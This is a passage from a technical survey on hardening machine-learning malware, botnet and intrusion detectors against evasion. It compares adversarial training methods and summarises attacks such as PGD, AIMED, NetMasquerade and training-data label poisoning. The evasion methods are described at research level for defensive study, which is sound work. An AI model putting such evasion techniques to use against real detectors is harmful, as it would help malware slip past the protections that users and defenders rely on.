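If h mislabels many of the test files, the correct rule is itself a rule of the kind that step 3 looks for. The procedure therefore can't stop while many errors remain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test files that the detector mislabels is at most

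ε = √( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

where d is the VC dimension. The share of genuine files that it would reject is also at most ε. A weighted sum of five features has a VC dimension of 6, so with a million training files and a million test files, ε is about 1.6%. With 10,000 features, a more realistic number for an Android detector, ε is about 65% and the guarantee is useless. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can do much better.

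Even a 1.6% error rate is too high when malware is rare. If 100 of the million test files are malicious, a detector that misses all of them has mislabelled only 0.01% of the files, well within the guarantee. The procedure therefore protects better against an attacker who floods the detector with malicious files than against one who sends a single effective variant.

The guarantee also allows the detector to abstain on any number of altered files, even all of them. Someone then has to examine or block those files. In the example with eight cut-points, a detector could abstain on every program that opens one to seven files. It would never mislabel a variant, whatever s is, but it would give no verdict on any program whose count the attacker had changed. Lechner and colleagues use a similar example to show that a detector that is allowed to abstain can succeed without an oracle in a case where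 one that has to label everything fails even with a perfect oracle.

Goldwasser and colleagues' procedure needs the whole batch of test files because a file that fools the detector can look ordinary on its own and become suspicious only when many like it arrive. An antivirus product usually has to decide about each file as it arrives. It could run the procedure every night on that day's files, but some malicious files would already have done damage by then.

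Newer work removes the need for a batch. In Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, files arrive one at a time and the attacker can insert any number of them. The learner may abstain on inserted files at no cost. If it knows the distribution of the genuine files, then over T files it makes at most

d · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

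mistakes and wrongly abstains on two genuine files on average. With d = 6 and a million files, that is at most 288 mistakes. The learner needs to know what ordinary files look like, but it needs no knowledge of attacks.

No defender knows that distribution exactly, however. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, showed that a learner doesn't need to know it for any class with a finite VC dimension, provided that the attacker chooses the inserted files in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found that the best possible rate for this case is about √(dT) mistakes and as many wrong abstentions. Ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 2,400 of each in the example. For attackers who adapt as they go, these results cover only certain classes, such as weighted sums. The learner must also learn the correct label soon after each prediction, which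 is often impossible with malware.

### Perfect detection is impossible

An older result limits every detector, however its developers build it. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs and supposed that a procedure D could always recognise one from its code. An attacker could then write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as harmless. Either classification would be wrong, so D can't exist. This rules out a perfect detector, but not one that makes occasional mistakes. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and missed viruses, and Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, argues that defenders should look for methods that work well in practice.

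No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, which Cohen proved for versions of a virus. A perfect attack oracle is therefore impossible when the perturbation set contains every program equivalent to the original. Given a detector that flags everything except one program, such an oracle could be used to decide whether that program is equivalent to the original. A perfect oracle is possible only for a narrower set, such as the variants that a fixed list of safe edits can produce.

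### Assumptions that real detectors break

Most of the positive results assume that some rule in the class gets every variant right. The toy detector's features make this impossible, because the backup program and one of the ransomware variants have the same five feature values. For such cases, Montasser and colleagues show that a simple method with a perfect oracle can guarantee at most about twice the robust risk of the best rule in the class. If the best rule fails on 10% of files, the method fails on at most about 20%. They also give a method that gets close to the best rule's robust risk, but the number of oracle calls it makes can grow exponentially with the number of training files.

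The results on oracles and known perturbation sets also assume that future files, before any attack, come from the same distribution as the training files, but malware changes too quickly for this to hold. The perturbation sets must stay fixed too, because an oracle built from an outdated description of them will also be outdated.

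## Whether unrealistic attacks prepare a detector for real ones

An attack oracle in these theorems returns only variants that the attacker could produce. Producing such variants from malware can be slow, whereas changing the numbers a detector receives takes a fraction of a second. If training on the changed numbers protected detectors equally well, a defender would not need a generator of working attacks or an accurate description of the attacker's limits.

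The standard low-compute attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which comes from image recognition. PGD calculates how each feature affects the detector's output, moves all the features a small step in the direction that increases the detector's error, and repeats this many times. If the total change exceeds a set limit, PGD reduces it to that limit.

On the toy detector, PGD would lower a and b and raise c, d and e. In a common version, each feature moves by the same amount. After each has moved by 0.25, the ransomware's score is 0.75 × (3 + 4) − 0.25 × (2 + 3 + 2) = 3.5, below the threshold of 4. But a program either has a trait or doesn't, so no program has these feature values.

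### Three comparisons

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two kinds of training on three tasks. For each task, they hardened one model with an unrealistic attack and another with a realistic one, using the same number of altered examples. They then ran a realistic attack on both.

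One task was to detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of infected computers under an attacker's control. The detector was a neural network that classifies traffic by its statistics. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes these statistics but keeps them consistent with one another. All of FENCE's examples satisfied a list of consistency rules, and none of PGD's did.

Another task was detecting Windows malware with a random forest. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits actual files, runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work, and builds new variants from the most promising ones.

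The third task was text classification. The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, introduces misspellings, and a proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of its successful examples.

The table gives robust accuracy, the share of altered examples that a model still classifies correctly:

| Task | Realistic attack | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
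|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News articles | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |

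Training a botnet detector on PGD attacks protected it as well as training it on FENCE attacks, and weakened ordinary detection less. On the Virut data, the original detector scored a randomly chosen botnet example above a randomly chosen harmless one 79.96% of the time. This fell to 78.75% after training on PGD and to 71.91% after training on FENCE.

For malware, PGD was almost useless, with a gain of 0.58 percentage points, or about six of the 1,069 test files. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, a search method that follows rules about which features can change and how they relate to one another. All its examples satisfied the rules, but robust accuracy after training on them was 75.75%, slightly lower than with no hardening. Raising the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference for any of the methods.

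For text, training on misspellings helped somewhat. It improved resistance to TextFooler by between 12% and 31% as much as training on TextFooler did. Training for four times as long didn't close the gap.

The time needed to generate attacks can differ greatly. PGD took 0.002 seconds per malware example, while AIMED took 45.3 seconds, over 22,000 times as long. Generating 1,500 examples one after another would take 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED. For botnets, where PGD worked, the difference was much smaller, at 0.12 seconds against 0.95. MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per malware example, nearly as long as AIMED, and gave no protection.

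### Direction and size of the changes

To explain these results, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured whether the attacks changed the same example in the same direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If a real attacker adds c and d to the toy ransomware, its features change by (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). The PGD attack above changed them by (−0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The cosine similarity of the two changes is about 0.63.

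They also measured the size of each change, divided by the distance from the original example to the nearest example that the model correctly assigns to the attacker's target class. For a malicious file, a value of 1 means that the change was as large as the distance to the nearest harmless file that the model classifies correctly.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Size, unrealistic attack | Size, realistic attack |
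|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

PGD and FENCE changed the botnet detector's inputs in nearly the same direction. Both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. The detector seems to have had one serious weakness, and training on either attack fixed it.

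AIMED's changes to malware pointed in a different direction from PGD's and were about 2,000 times as large. AIMED altered 350 features in more than half of its examples, and most of its changes involved the system functions a program imports. PGD changed almost all of the 24,222 features very slightly. MoEvA2 changed only features that count how often each byte occurs, probably because the rules for those were easy to satisfy.

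Direction and size can't be the whole explanation. The two text attacks were as similar to each other in direction as the botnet attacks were, and closer in size, yet training on misspellings gave only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the synonym attack's examples. These were more spread out in the model's internal representation, by 72% for positive film reviews, so training on misspellings left many of the model's weak spots uncorrected.

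The malware comparison also put PGD at a disadvantage. PGD needs a detector whose output changes smoothly with its input, and a random forest's output doesn't. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore generated the PGD examples against a separate neural network and used them to train the forest. The examples may have exploited weaknesses that the forest didn't have. PGD's changes were also far smaller than AIMED's, so the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that a feature-space attack with larger changes would have worked.

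Unrealistic attacks seem to help prepare a detector for real ones if they include changes like those a real attacker makes, even if many of their other changes are impossible. In PDF experiments by Tong and colleagues, the simulated attacker could produce examples very different from the original file, and training on them gave considerable protection against real attacks.

The failure of MoEvA2 also shows that a description of the attacker's limits is not always enough. Its rules described which lists of features are consistent, but many consistent lists are nothing like what a real attack produces. Tong and colleagues' description was more useful because it specified what the malware needed in order to work, and their search explored changes to nearly everything else.

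### Changed pixels and working malware

Li and colleagues used PGD as the pixel attack on their image-based detector, so their study also compares an unrealistic attack with a realistic one, MalGuise. Each monthly update to the detector used 500 newly labelled files, and the tests covered five months of 2024.

They used PGD with two limits, which allowed each pixel to change by up to 2 or 8 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives averages for the original detector and three hardened versions:

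| Training | Success of PGD, limit 8 | Success of MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, limit 2 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, limit 8 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Neither kind of training reliably protected against the other attack. MalGuise succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time against the six versions of the detector trained on PGD, compared with 12.9% against the original. Results varied so much from month to month that these differences mean little. MalGuise also rarely succeeded against the original detector, so PGD training had little room to help.

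Li and colleagues attribute this to how the two attacks change the image. PGD alters every pixel slightly, while MalGuise rewrites a few parts of the program and leaves most of the image unchanged. They suggest that the original detector already resisted MalGuise because its neural network, first trained on ordinary photographs, responds more to an image's overall structure than to small local changes.

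The training could fail even against a stronger version of the same attack. A detector trained with the limit of 2 stopped nearly all PGD attacks within that limit, but three quarters of the attacks with a limit of 8 succeeded. Training with the larger limit fixed this, but the detector then missed more unaltered malware.

Li and colleagues propose running a PGD-trained detector and a MalGuise-trained detector together and flagging a file if either one does. They haven't tested this combination, and it could raise more false alarms.

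### What an attacker controls in network traffic

Unrealistic attacks might be good enough for intrusion detection in general, as they were in the botnet result, because network traffic differs from malware. Many intrusion detectors ignore the contents of packets, which are often encrypted, and measure only their sizes, timing and number. An attacker can therefore change those measurements without rewriting a program.

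But the attacker controls only part of a network flow, the series of packets that two machines exchange in one connection. Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, consider two kinds of attacker. One is at an end of the connection and can delay packets, add dummy data to them, or send extra ones. The other controls a router along the way and, in their experiments, can only delay packets. The altered traffic must still achieve the attacker's goal, so someone flooding a server with requests can't slow them down too much.

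*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) points out that statistics such as bytes per second depend partly on the packets the victim sends in response, and that an attacker can influence these statistics only through their own packets.

Features also constrain one another. Suppose an attacker sends 100 bytes, the victim replies with 400, and the attacker sends another 100. The flow has 600 bytes and an average packet size of 200. If an average of 300 would get it past the detector, the attacker can add 150 bytes to each of their two packets, but this raises the total to 900 bytes. An average of 1,200 is impossible with three packets, because the attacker's two would need 1,600 bytes each and the usual maximum is 1,500. The attacker could send more packets, but that would change the packet count and the timing.

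Checking such relations catches the most obvious mistakes but doesn't prove that an attack is possible. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* enforced eight of them but couldn't guarantee that each altered flow corresponded to a real series of packets.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) changes features directly instead of editing traffic. The changes are at most 0.1 on a normalised scale, and the paper argues that an attacker could plausibly make changes of that size. It also argues that a model that withstands white-box attacks must withstand weaker black-box ones. That is true only if black-box attackers have to keep their changes within the same limit, and attackers who edit real traffic don't.

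### Botnet detectors and search attacks

The perfect scores for botnet detection came from tests with FENCE, which finds its changes by following the detector's gradient, as PGD does. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no existing attack that edits real botnet traffic. FENCE's designers say its feature lists always correspond to possible traffic, but the experiment didn't involve sending any.

Other work on the same collection of botnet traffic suggests that gradient attacks can be a poor test of a detector. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) attacked a neural network whose input features have 360 relations between them. Ordinary PGD fooled the detector every time, but never with feature values that satisfied all the relations. A version of PGD that took the relations into account never succeeded either.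 MoEvA2, the search method that had not helped harden the malware detector, succeeded every time.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) later tested three gradient attacks, including a new one designed to handle such relations, on five other neural networks. None of the attacks reduced accuracy on the botnet data. A detector can therefore appear robust to gradient attacks without any hardening.

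FENCE evaded the unhardened Neris detector every time, so its failure after PGD training is evidence that the detector improved. The experiment does not show whether a search like MoEvA2 would still have evaded the hardened detector.

In the 2021 experiments, training on consistent examples did work against the search, reducing MoEvA2's success rate on the botnet data from 100% to 0.80%. The same paper reports that adding constraints among the features works equally well. But if the detector's own software calculates the features, real traffic satisfies such constraints automatically, so this second defence may stop only attackers who edit the feature values directly.

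### Attacks on real traffic

Disguising an attack as normal activity is an old idea. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto described mimicry attacks, which hide malicious behaviour in sequences of system calls that a host-based detector classifies as normal. In 2006, Prahlad Fogla and colleagues described blending attacks, which make the bytes in malicious packets resemble those in ordinary traffic.

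Newer attacks use models trained on ordinary traffic. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Traffic-BERT, on the packet sizes and delays in more than a million harmless flows from public recordings. A reinforcement learning agent then chooses where to change a malicious flow, and Traffic-BERT supplies values typical of harmless traffic. The agent's only information about the detector is whether the traffic got through.

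Liu and colleagues tested this attack, NetMasquerade, on six detectors with twelve kinds of recorded malicious traffic, including network scans, floods and botnets. On average, more than 96% of malicious flows evaded detection after at most ten modification steps each. Randomly changing the timing of the same number of packets succeeded only 11% to 22% of the time, depending on the detector. The disguise barely weakened the floods, which kept almost the same sending rate.

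NetMasquerade depends on feedback from probing the detector. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) notes that frequent probing can set off alarms. NetMasquerade usually needed between 1,000 and 2,000 probes, which Liu and colleagues say is too few to trigger the alarms in common products. Against one detector, the attack reached about 70% of its eventual success rate after 500 probes. The attacker must also be able to tell whether a probe got through. Liu and colleagues assume a system that reveals this by dropping malicious packets, but a detector that only alerts an analyst wouldn't provide this signal.

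Some attacks don't involve probing the detector. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes two of these, DiffuPac and ETA. DiffuPac blends malicious packets with related harmless ones, and ETA looks for changes that fool many types of model. Both need training data that resembles traffic on the victim's network, which an outsider may not have.

Liu and colleagues argue that feature-space defences fail against NetMasquerade because a small edit to the traffic can greatly change its features. A single extra packet can alter the packet count, the total size and several timing statistics at once. Similarly, AIMED's edits to malware changed the files' features far more than PGD had in training.

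Liu and colleagues' experiment supports this only in part. They tested only one defence, BARS, which certifies a detector's verdict for changes up to a certain distance in the feature space. NetMasquerade still had a high success rate against two detectors protected by BARS, and on some data it did better than it had without BARS. They say detectors trained on PGD would fail too, but they didn't test any. They suggest certificates that limit the attacker's edits, such as the number of inserted packets. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates for traffic analysis that work with many types of model. Liu and colleagues also recommend training on altered packets, but left this for future work.

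### Training on traffic that could exist

Jin and Apostolaki did test that kind of training. Their system, PANTS, starts with PGD and then looks for real packets that come close to what PGD found:

1. Calculate the features of an ordinary flow and use PGD to find feature values that would fool the model.
2. Rank the features by how much PGD changed them.
3. Take the most-changed feature and ask a solver for a series of packets with that value. The solver must also obey the rules of the network and the attacker's limits.
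4. If no such series exists, drop that feature. Otherwise keep it.
5. Repeat with the next feature on the list, up to a set number of features.
6. Calculate the true features of each series the solver found, and check whether it fools the model.

In the three-packet example, the solver would find packets with an average size of 300 bytes but report that an average of 1,200 is impossible. PANTS would then drop the average packet size and try to match the other features. The final check is necessary because the packets match only some of the values that PGD chose.

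PANTS produced about 1.7 examples a second, and its median success rate was 35.31%, compared with 19.57% for Amoeba, an attack based on reinforcement learning. Both success rates are much lower than NetMasquerade's, but the models and limits were different. An attacker at one end of the connection could lengthen a flow by at most 20% and insert at most 20 packets.

Jin and Apostolaki then compared ways of hardening models that identify which app produced a flow:

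- Replacing every training example with a PGD version, and generating new ones throughout training, made the models more robust but less accurate.
- Adding PGD examples to the ordinary training data didn't make them more robust.
- Adding Amoeba's examples protected them against Amoeba but not PANTS.
- Adding examples from PANTS protected them against both. Their accuracy, which had ranged from 76.7% to 82.1%, now ranged from 74.0% to 81.4%.

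The next table gives the average improvement in robustness across all the tasks when PANTS, Amoeba and a third attack, BAP, targeted the hardened models:

| Attack on the hardened models | Improvement after training on PANTS | Improvement after training on Amoeba |
|---|---|---|
| PANTS | 57.65% | 20.89% |
| Amoeba | 49.98% | 36.89% |
| BAP | 50.52% | 7.50% |

Both PANTS and Amoeba produce flows that an attacker could send, so realism alone doesn't explain the difference. Jin and Apostolaki suspect that Amoeba keeps exploiting one weakness instead of looking for others. In McFadden and colleagues' Android experiments, reinforcement learning produced the more varied attacks and the better training data, so the type of algorithm doesn't determine how useful its attacks will be.

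The PGD results also cast some doubt on the contrast between botnets and malware. PGD helped Jin and Apostolaki's models when they generated new examples throughout training, but not when they added examples to the existing data. Dyrmishi and colleagues generated examples throughout training for botnets, where PGD worked, but added a fixed batch for malware, where it didn't. The training procedure may therefore explain some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because a fixed batch of AIMED examples did protect the malware detector.

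PANTS has been tested on models that identify apps, recognise VPN connections and estimate video quality, but on none that detect attacks. Malicious traffic would need its own rules about what an attacker can change without breaking the attack. To use PANTS, someone has to write down those rules, how the detector calculates its features, and the constraints of the network. The solver can then generate realistic training examples without earlier evasions to copy.

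## Whether training carries over to changes the attacker adds later

A generator like PANTS can only use the changes its designers knew about when they wrote its rules, and attackers keep looking for others. McFadden and colleagues use the term "capability drift" for when an attacker becomes able to make new changes. They measured how much of a detector's hardening remains effective after this happens.

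### Hardening with half of the changes

McFadden and colleagues divided their list of transplantable code pieces in half. The defender generated attacks with one half only and hardened seven Android detectors over 15 rounds, as in the main experiment. The attackers began with the same half. They then received another tenth of the full list at each of five steps, or roughly 314 new pieces at a time, until they had all of it. The table gives attack success rates:

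| Attacker used in training | Greedy attacker, same half | Learned attacker, same half | Learned attacker, full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 14.6% | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| Greedy | 26.6% | 49.5% | 96.1% |

Detectors hardened on the learned attacker resisted it better at every step, but their lead shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5. The variety of their training attacks had helped a great deal against an unfamiliar search method but helped much less against unfamiliar changes.

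When the defender had trained on the full list, the same kind of attacker succeeded only 9.9% of the time, so the drop in protection came almost entirely from the half of the list that the defender lacked. The attacker succeeded 91.3% of the time against detectors hardened on half the list and 99.9% of the time against detectors with no hardening, so hardening on half the list helped very little once the attacker had the rest.

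The test was mild in one respect, because the new pieces were also code from harmless Android apps and were inserted in the same way as the old ones. A real attacker might make a different kind of change. But the test was also harsh, since few attackers double their options so quickly, and the attackers in this test could also see the detector's scores.

Similarly, MalGAN succeeded every time against most of the PDF detectors trained on EvadeML. But Bostani and colleagues got protection against changes unknown to the defender by training on feature-space attacks that respected limits learned from ordinary apps. The weakness may therefore come from training on a list of known changes rather than from training on attacks in general.

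### A late addition to the toy detector

Suppose the defender of the toy detector knows only that attackers can add c and d. After the first round of retraining, the weights are 3, 4, −1, −2 and −2. Every variant the generator can make now scores at least 4, so training stops, and the detector is fully robust by the defender's own test.

Then the attacker learns to add e. The variant with c, d and e scores 7 − 1 − 2 − 2 = 2 and passes. The variant with d and e scores 3 and also passes. Training left the weight of e at −2 because no training example contained e. A real detector has thousands of features, and training may leave many of their weights unchanged for the same reason.

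A defender who assumed that everything except a and b could change would have covered e without knowing about it. The monotonic version of the detector would also have worked, since it scores the ransomware 7 whatever the attacker adds. Neither approach would help if the attacker found a way to lower b. *Phantomware* gives a realistic example, in which a ransomware family stops encrypting files directly and works through another running process instead. The program does the same harm through quite different behavior, which a generator that only pads or rearranges existing samples is unlikely to anticipate.

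### Monthly updates with and without fresh attacks

Malware also changes when nobody is attacking a particular detector. McFadden and colleagues' detectors, trained on apps from 2021, missed 35.6% of other malware from that year, 63.8% from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. Evasion probably explains some of this increase too, since malware authors adapt to whatever detectors are in use. The malware that an ageing detector still catches also becomes easier to disguise. Black-box attacks succeeded 70.0% of the time on malware from the training year and 95.4% of the time on malware from three years later.

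Defenders therefore have to keep learning from new samples, whatever they think of generated attacks. In a three-year experiment, McFadden and colleagues updated detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because the detector was least certain about them. They compared this with hardening, and with robust active learning, their name for adding a round of generated attacks to each monthly update. The table gives averages over the three years:

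| Method | F1 on unaltered apps | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening only | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Training on ordinary new samples nearly doubled the F1 score but hardly reduced the attacks' success, while training on generated attacks reduced their success but hardly changed the F1 score. At least on Android, monthly changes to the detector gave almost no protection alone, although *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that detectors which keep changing are especially hard to evade.

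The very low success rates should be interpreted with some caution because the attackers were fixed policies that never adapted. They succeeded 0.1% of the time against detectors protected by hardening alone, while attackers newly trained against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, though over a different test period.

The list of code pieces also stayed the same for all three years. Robust active learning keeps a detector from losing its earlier hardening as the malware changes, but it would not have helped with the second half of the list in the capability drift experiment unless someone had added those pieces to the generator.

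### Learning from captured variants

The monthly updates in that experiment contained ordinary malware, not malware altered to evade the detectors being tested, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a defender could learn from captured attacks. Herzog and colleagues' test of the ordinary version of MalSets is more informative because its updates did include altered apps. Attack success fell to 24.5%, although the defender had no attack generator. Captured attacks can evidently provide much of the benefit of generated ones, provided that the defender obtains them and labels them correctly.

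Both conditions are hard to meet, because a good evasive variant is one that nobody has recognised. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless if, at least 30 days after it first appeared, no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged it. The 6,315 malicious files that every product missed at first would have looked harmless on their first day. The researchers chose the 30-day wait and don't report how quickly the products caught up. A malicious file that went unnoticed for longer than 30 days could have been labelled harmless.

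Wrong labels can do more damage than missing samples. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) added altered malware labelled "harmless" to a detector's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the evasion rate against the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. If an attacker's variants go unrecognised and are labelled harmless, regular updates could therefore make the detector easier to evade. Waiting longer before assigning labels reduces this risk but delays the updates further.

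Joyce and colleagues' results also suggest that detecting evasive files is a different problem from detecting new ones. They tested their detector on 75 malware families absent from its training data and on files that antivirus products had initially missed. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are real, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The detector scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set, 0.899 on the new families and 0.572 on the initially missed files.

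Part of the fall from 0.997 comes from the mix of files, since this measure drops when malware is rare. Half of the ordinary test set was malicious, compared with about 2% of the files in the test with undetected malware. But the detector did much better on the test with new families, where only about 0.9% of the files were malicious, so novelty alone doesn't explain why the undetected files were so difficult. Something about them let them evade both the antivirus products and a detector that wasn't used to select them.

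### Making five samples go further

Even when defenders capture a new malware family, they may have only a few files from it. Of the 6,787 families in Joyce and colleagues' training and test data, 3,124 had five files or fewer.

*Phantomware* tested this situation on 57 families of Windows malware. For each family, MalConv was trained on five of its samples and about 44,500 malicious files from the other families, then tested on the family's next ten samples. It caught all ten for 34 of the families. Five captured samples may therefore be enough in many cases, but there was no comparison with a detector that had seen none of the family's samples, and the other families may have supplied most of the useful information.

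For the other 23 families, the study compared two ways of getting more training data from the five samples. The Phantomware method shifted the internal numbers of harmless files towards those of malware. The other method ran eleven attack tools on the samples and trained on the evasive variants. Phantomware improved detection in 20 of the 23 families, but it did better than training on the generated attacks in only five.

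The attack tools were slower and less reliable than Phantomware. Together, the eleven tools produced between 2 and 155 variants per family, and one tool produced more than half of the total. Running them all took 655 minutes per family, without checking that the variants still worked, while Phantomware took about six minutes. Creating 500 of Phantomware's artificial examples instead of 50 brought no further benefit, so its speed matters mainly because a defender could respond to a new campaign on the day it appears.

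The contribution of the captured samples themselves is less clear. In one test, the method shifted the harmless files in a direction taken from a different, randomly chosen family. The correct family's direction gave better detection in 14 of the 23 cases, and the wrong family's did at least as well in the other nine. Much of the gain may come from treating more files as suspicious, which would fit the rise in false alarms. Lowering the original detector's threshold might have caught some of the same samples.

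The method's resistance to deliberate evasion is also uncertain. After the Phantomware training, MalConv caught 1,886 of 1,961 altered files, or 96%. But the attack tools had altered those files to evade the original MalConv and were never run against the retrained version, which an adaptive attacker would probe.

### How real attackers evade detectors

Capability drift matters more if attackers succeed by finding new tricks than if they succeed by searching thoroughly through old ones. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They found no incidents that involved adversarial examples, let alone gradient calculations of the kind PGD uses.

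The researchers then examined a security company's phishing detector, in the study that NIST's taxonomy describes. They counted about 9,000 phishing pages for which the detector gave uncertain results in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Among a small number of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

Most of the difficult pages were difficult because they were new. If malware is similar, a defender who searches a fixed list of changes more and more thoroughly is working on the less common problem of old tricks. Those should be easier to handle, since anyone could have put them on the list beforehand.

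The sample, however, contains only pages that the detector scored as uncertain, so it would leave out the most successful attacks, which the detector passed with high confidence. Analysts also can't always tell from a finished page how its author came up with it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

Most research measures the effort behind an attack by counting queries, which leaves out the hours people spend thinking. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. But the winners were the last team to submit a solution, and the third-placed team was the first. In 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences, Apruzzese and colleagues found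 only three that gave a cost in money and none that counted human effort.

They conclude that attackers will choose the cheapest method that works, and that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge. Attackers also usually have to get past more than one model. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks such as repeated probing.

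*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about network intrusion. It argues that outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and usually can't query it, so simple changes made blindly are the most practical attack. NetMasquerade weakens the claim about querying, because it worked by observing only whether its traffic got through.

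Attackers who don't compute gradients may also have good substitutes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones. Defenders therefore can't rule out this kind of search just because an attacker doesn't compute gradients.

Collections of reported incidents do little to settle the question. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and notes that academics carried out some of the supposedly real-world attacks without malice. Joyce and colleagues' files are newer, from 2023 and 2024, and come from the wild, but their data show only which files the antivirus products missed, not how the malware writers evaded them. The phishing evidence is more than four years old. If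 Zhuo and colleagues are right that AI agents make tailored attacks cheap, attackers may have more reason to search than they did in 2022.

### Delay against narrowness

A defender who waits for attacks learns about changes that nobody on the defending side had thought of, but only after each attack has worked on somebody. The theoretical guarantees against a live attacker have the same drawback. Services like VirusTotal help because one victim's file can warn everyone else, though they help less against an attacker who tailors a variant to a single target.

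A defender who generates attacks doesn't have to wait for real ones, but the generated attacks cover only a narrow range. Košťál and Jureček describe a generator called AMG, whose attacker learned the weaknesses of the one detector it trained against. It evaded that detector 53.84% of the time but evaded commercial antivirus products only 2.31% of the time on average. Random choices from the same list of changes evaded those products 11.65% of the time.

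This matters little to defenders who run a generator against their own detector, because the attacks it produces exploit the weaknesses they want to fix. It matters more to anyone who trains on a ready-made collection of attacks. Košťál and Jureček released a collection of nearly 78,000 altered files, and three of their six generator configurations targeted the same 2018 detector. Another generator they describe, MalwareTotal, evaded two commercial products more than 92% of the time. It supports more kinds of changes than the others they tested, which probably helped, though its search method is also different.

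The two sources of attacks can complement each other. Suppose the toy detector has the weights it learned from c and d, and the defender captures ransomware with d and e, which scores 3. Retraining on that one file might change the weight of e from −2 to −1, which would raise the captured variant's score to 4. The variant with c, d and e would still score 7 − 1 − 2 − 1 = 3 and pass. But the defender now knows that attackers can add e and can put e on the generator's list. The generator will then find the remaining variant, perhaps before an attacker does.

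McFadden and colleagues recommend that defenders keep adapting their training to new capabilities, but they didn't test a defender whose list of changes grows during deployment. Their results suggest this approach could work, since training on the full list gave good protection. They leave open how quickly a defender could recognise a new change in a captured file and turn it into something a generator can use. Until the defender did this, the detector would be about as exposed as those trained on half the list.

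## Whether robustness can be measured without attacking the detector

A defender who keeps adding newly discovered changes to the generator's list may end up with a robust detector, but still has to find out whether it is robust. Most detectors lack the proof of robustness that a monotonic detector has, so their makers have to infer robustness from failed attacks.

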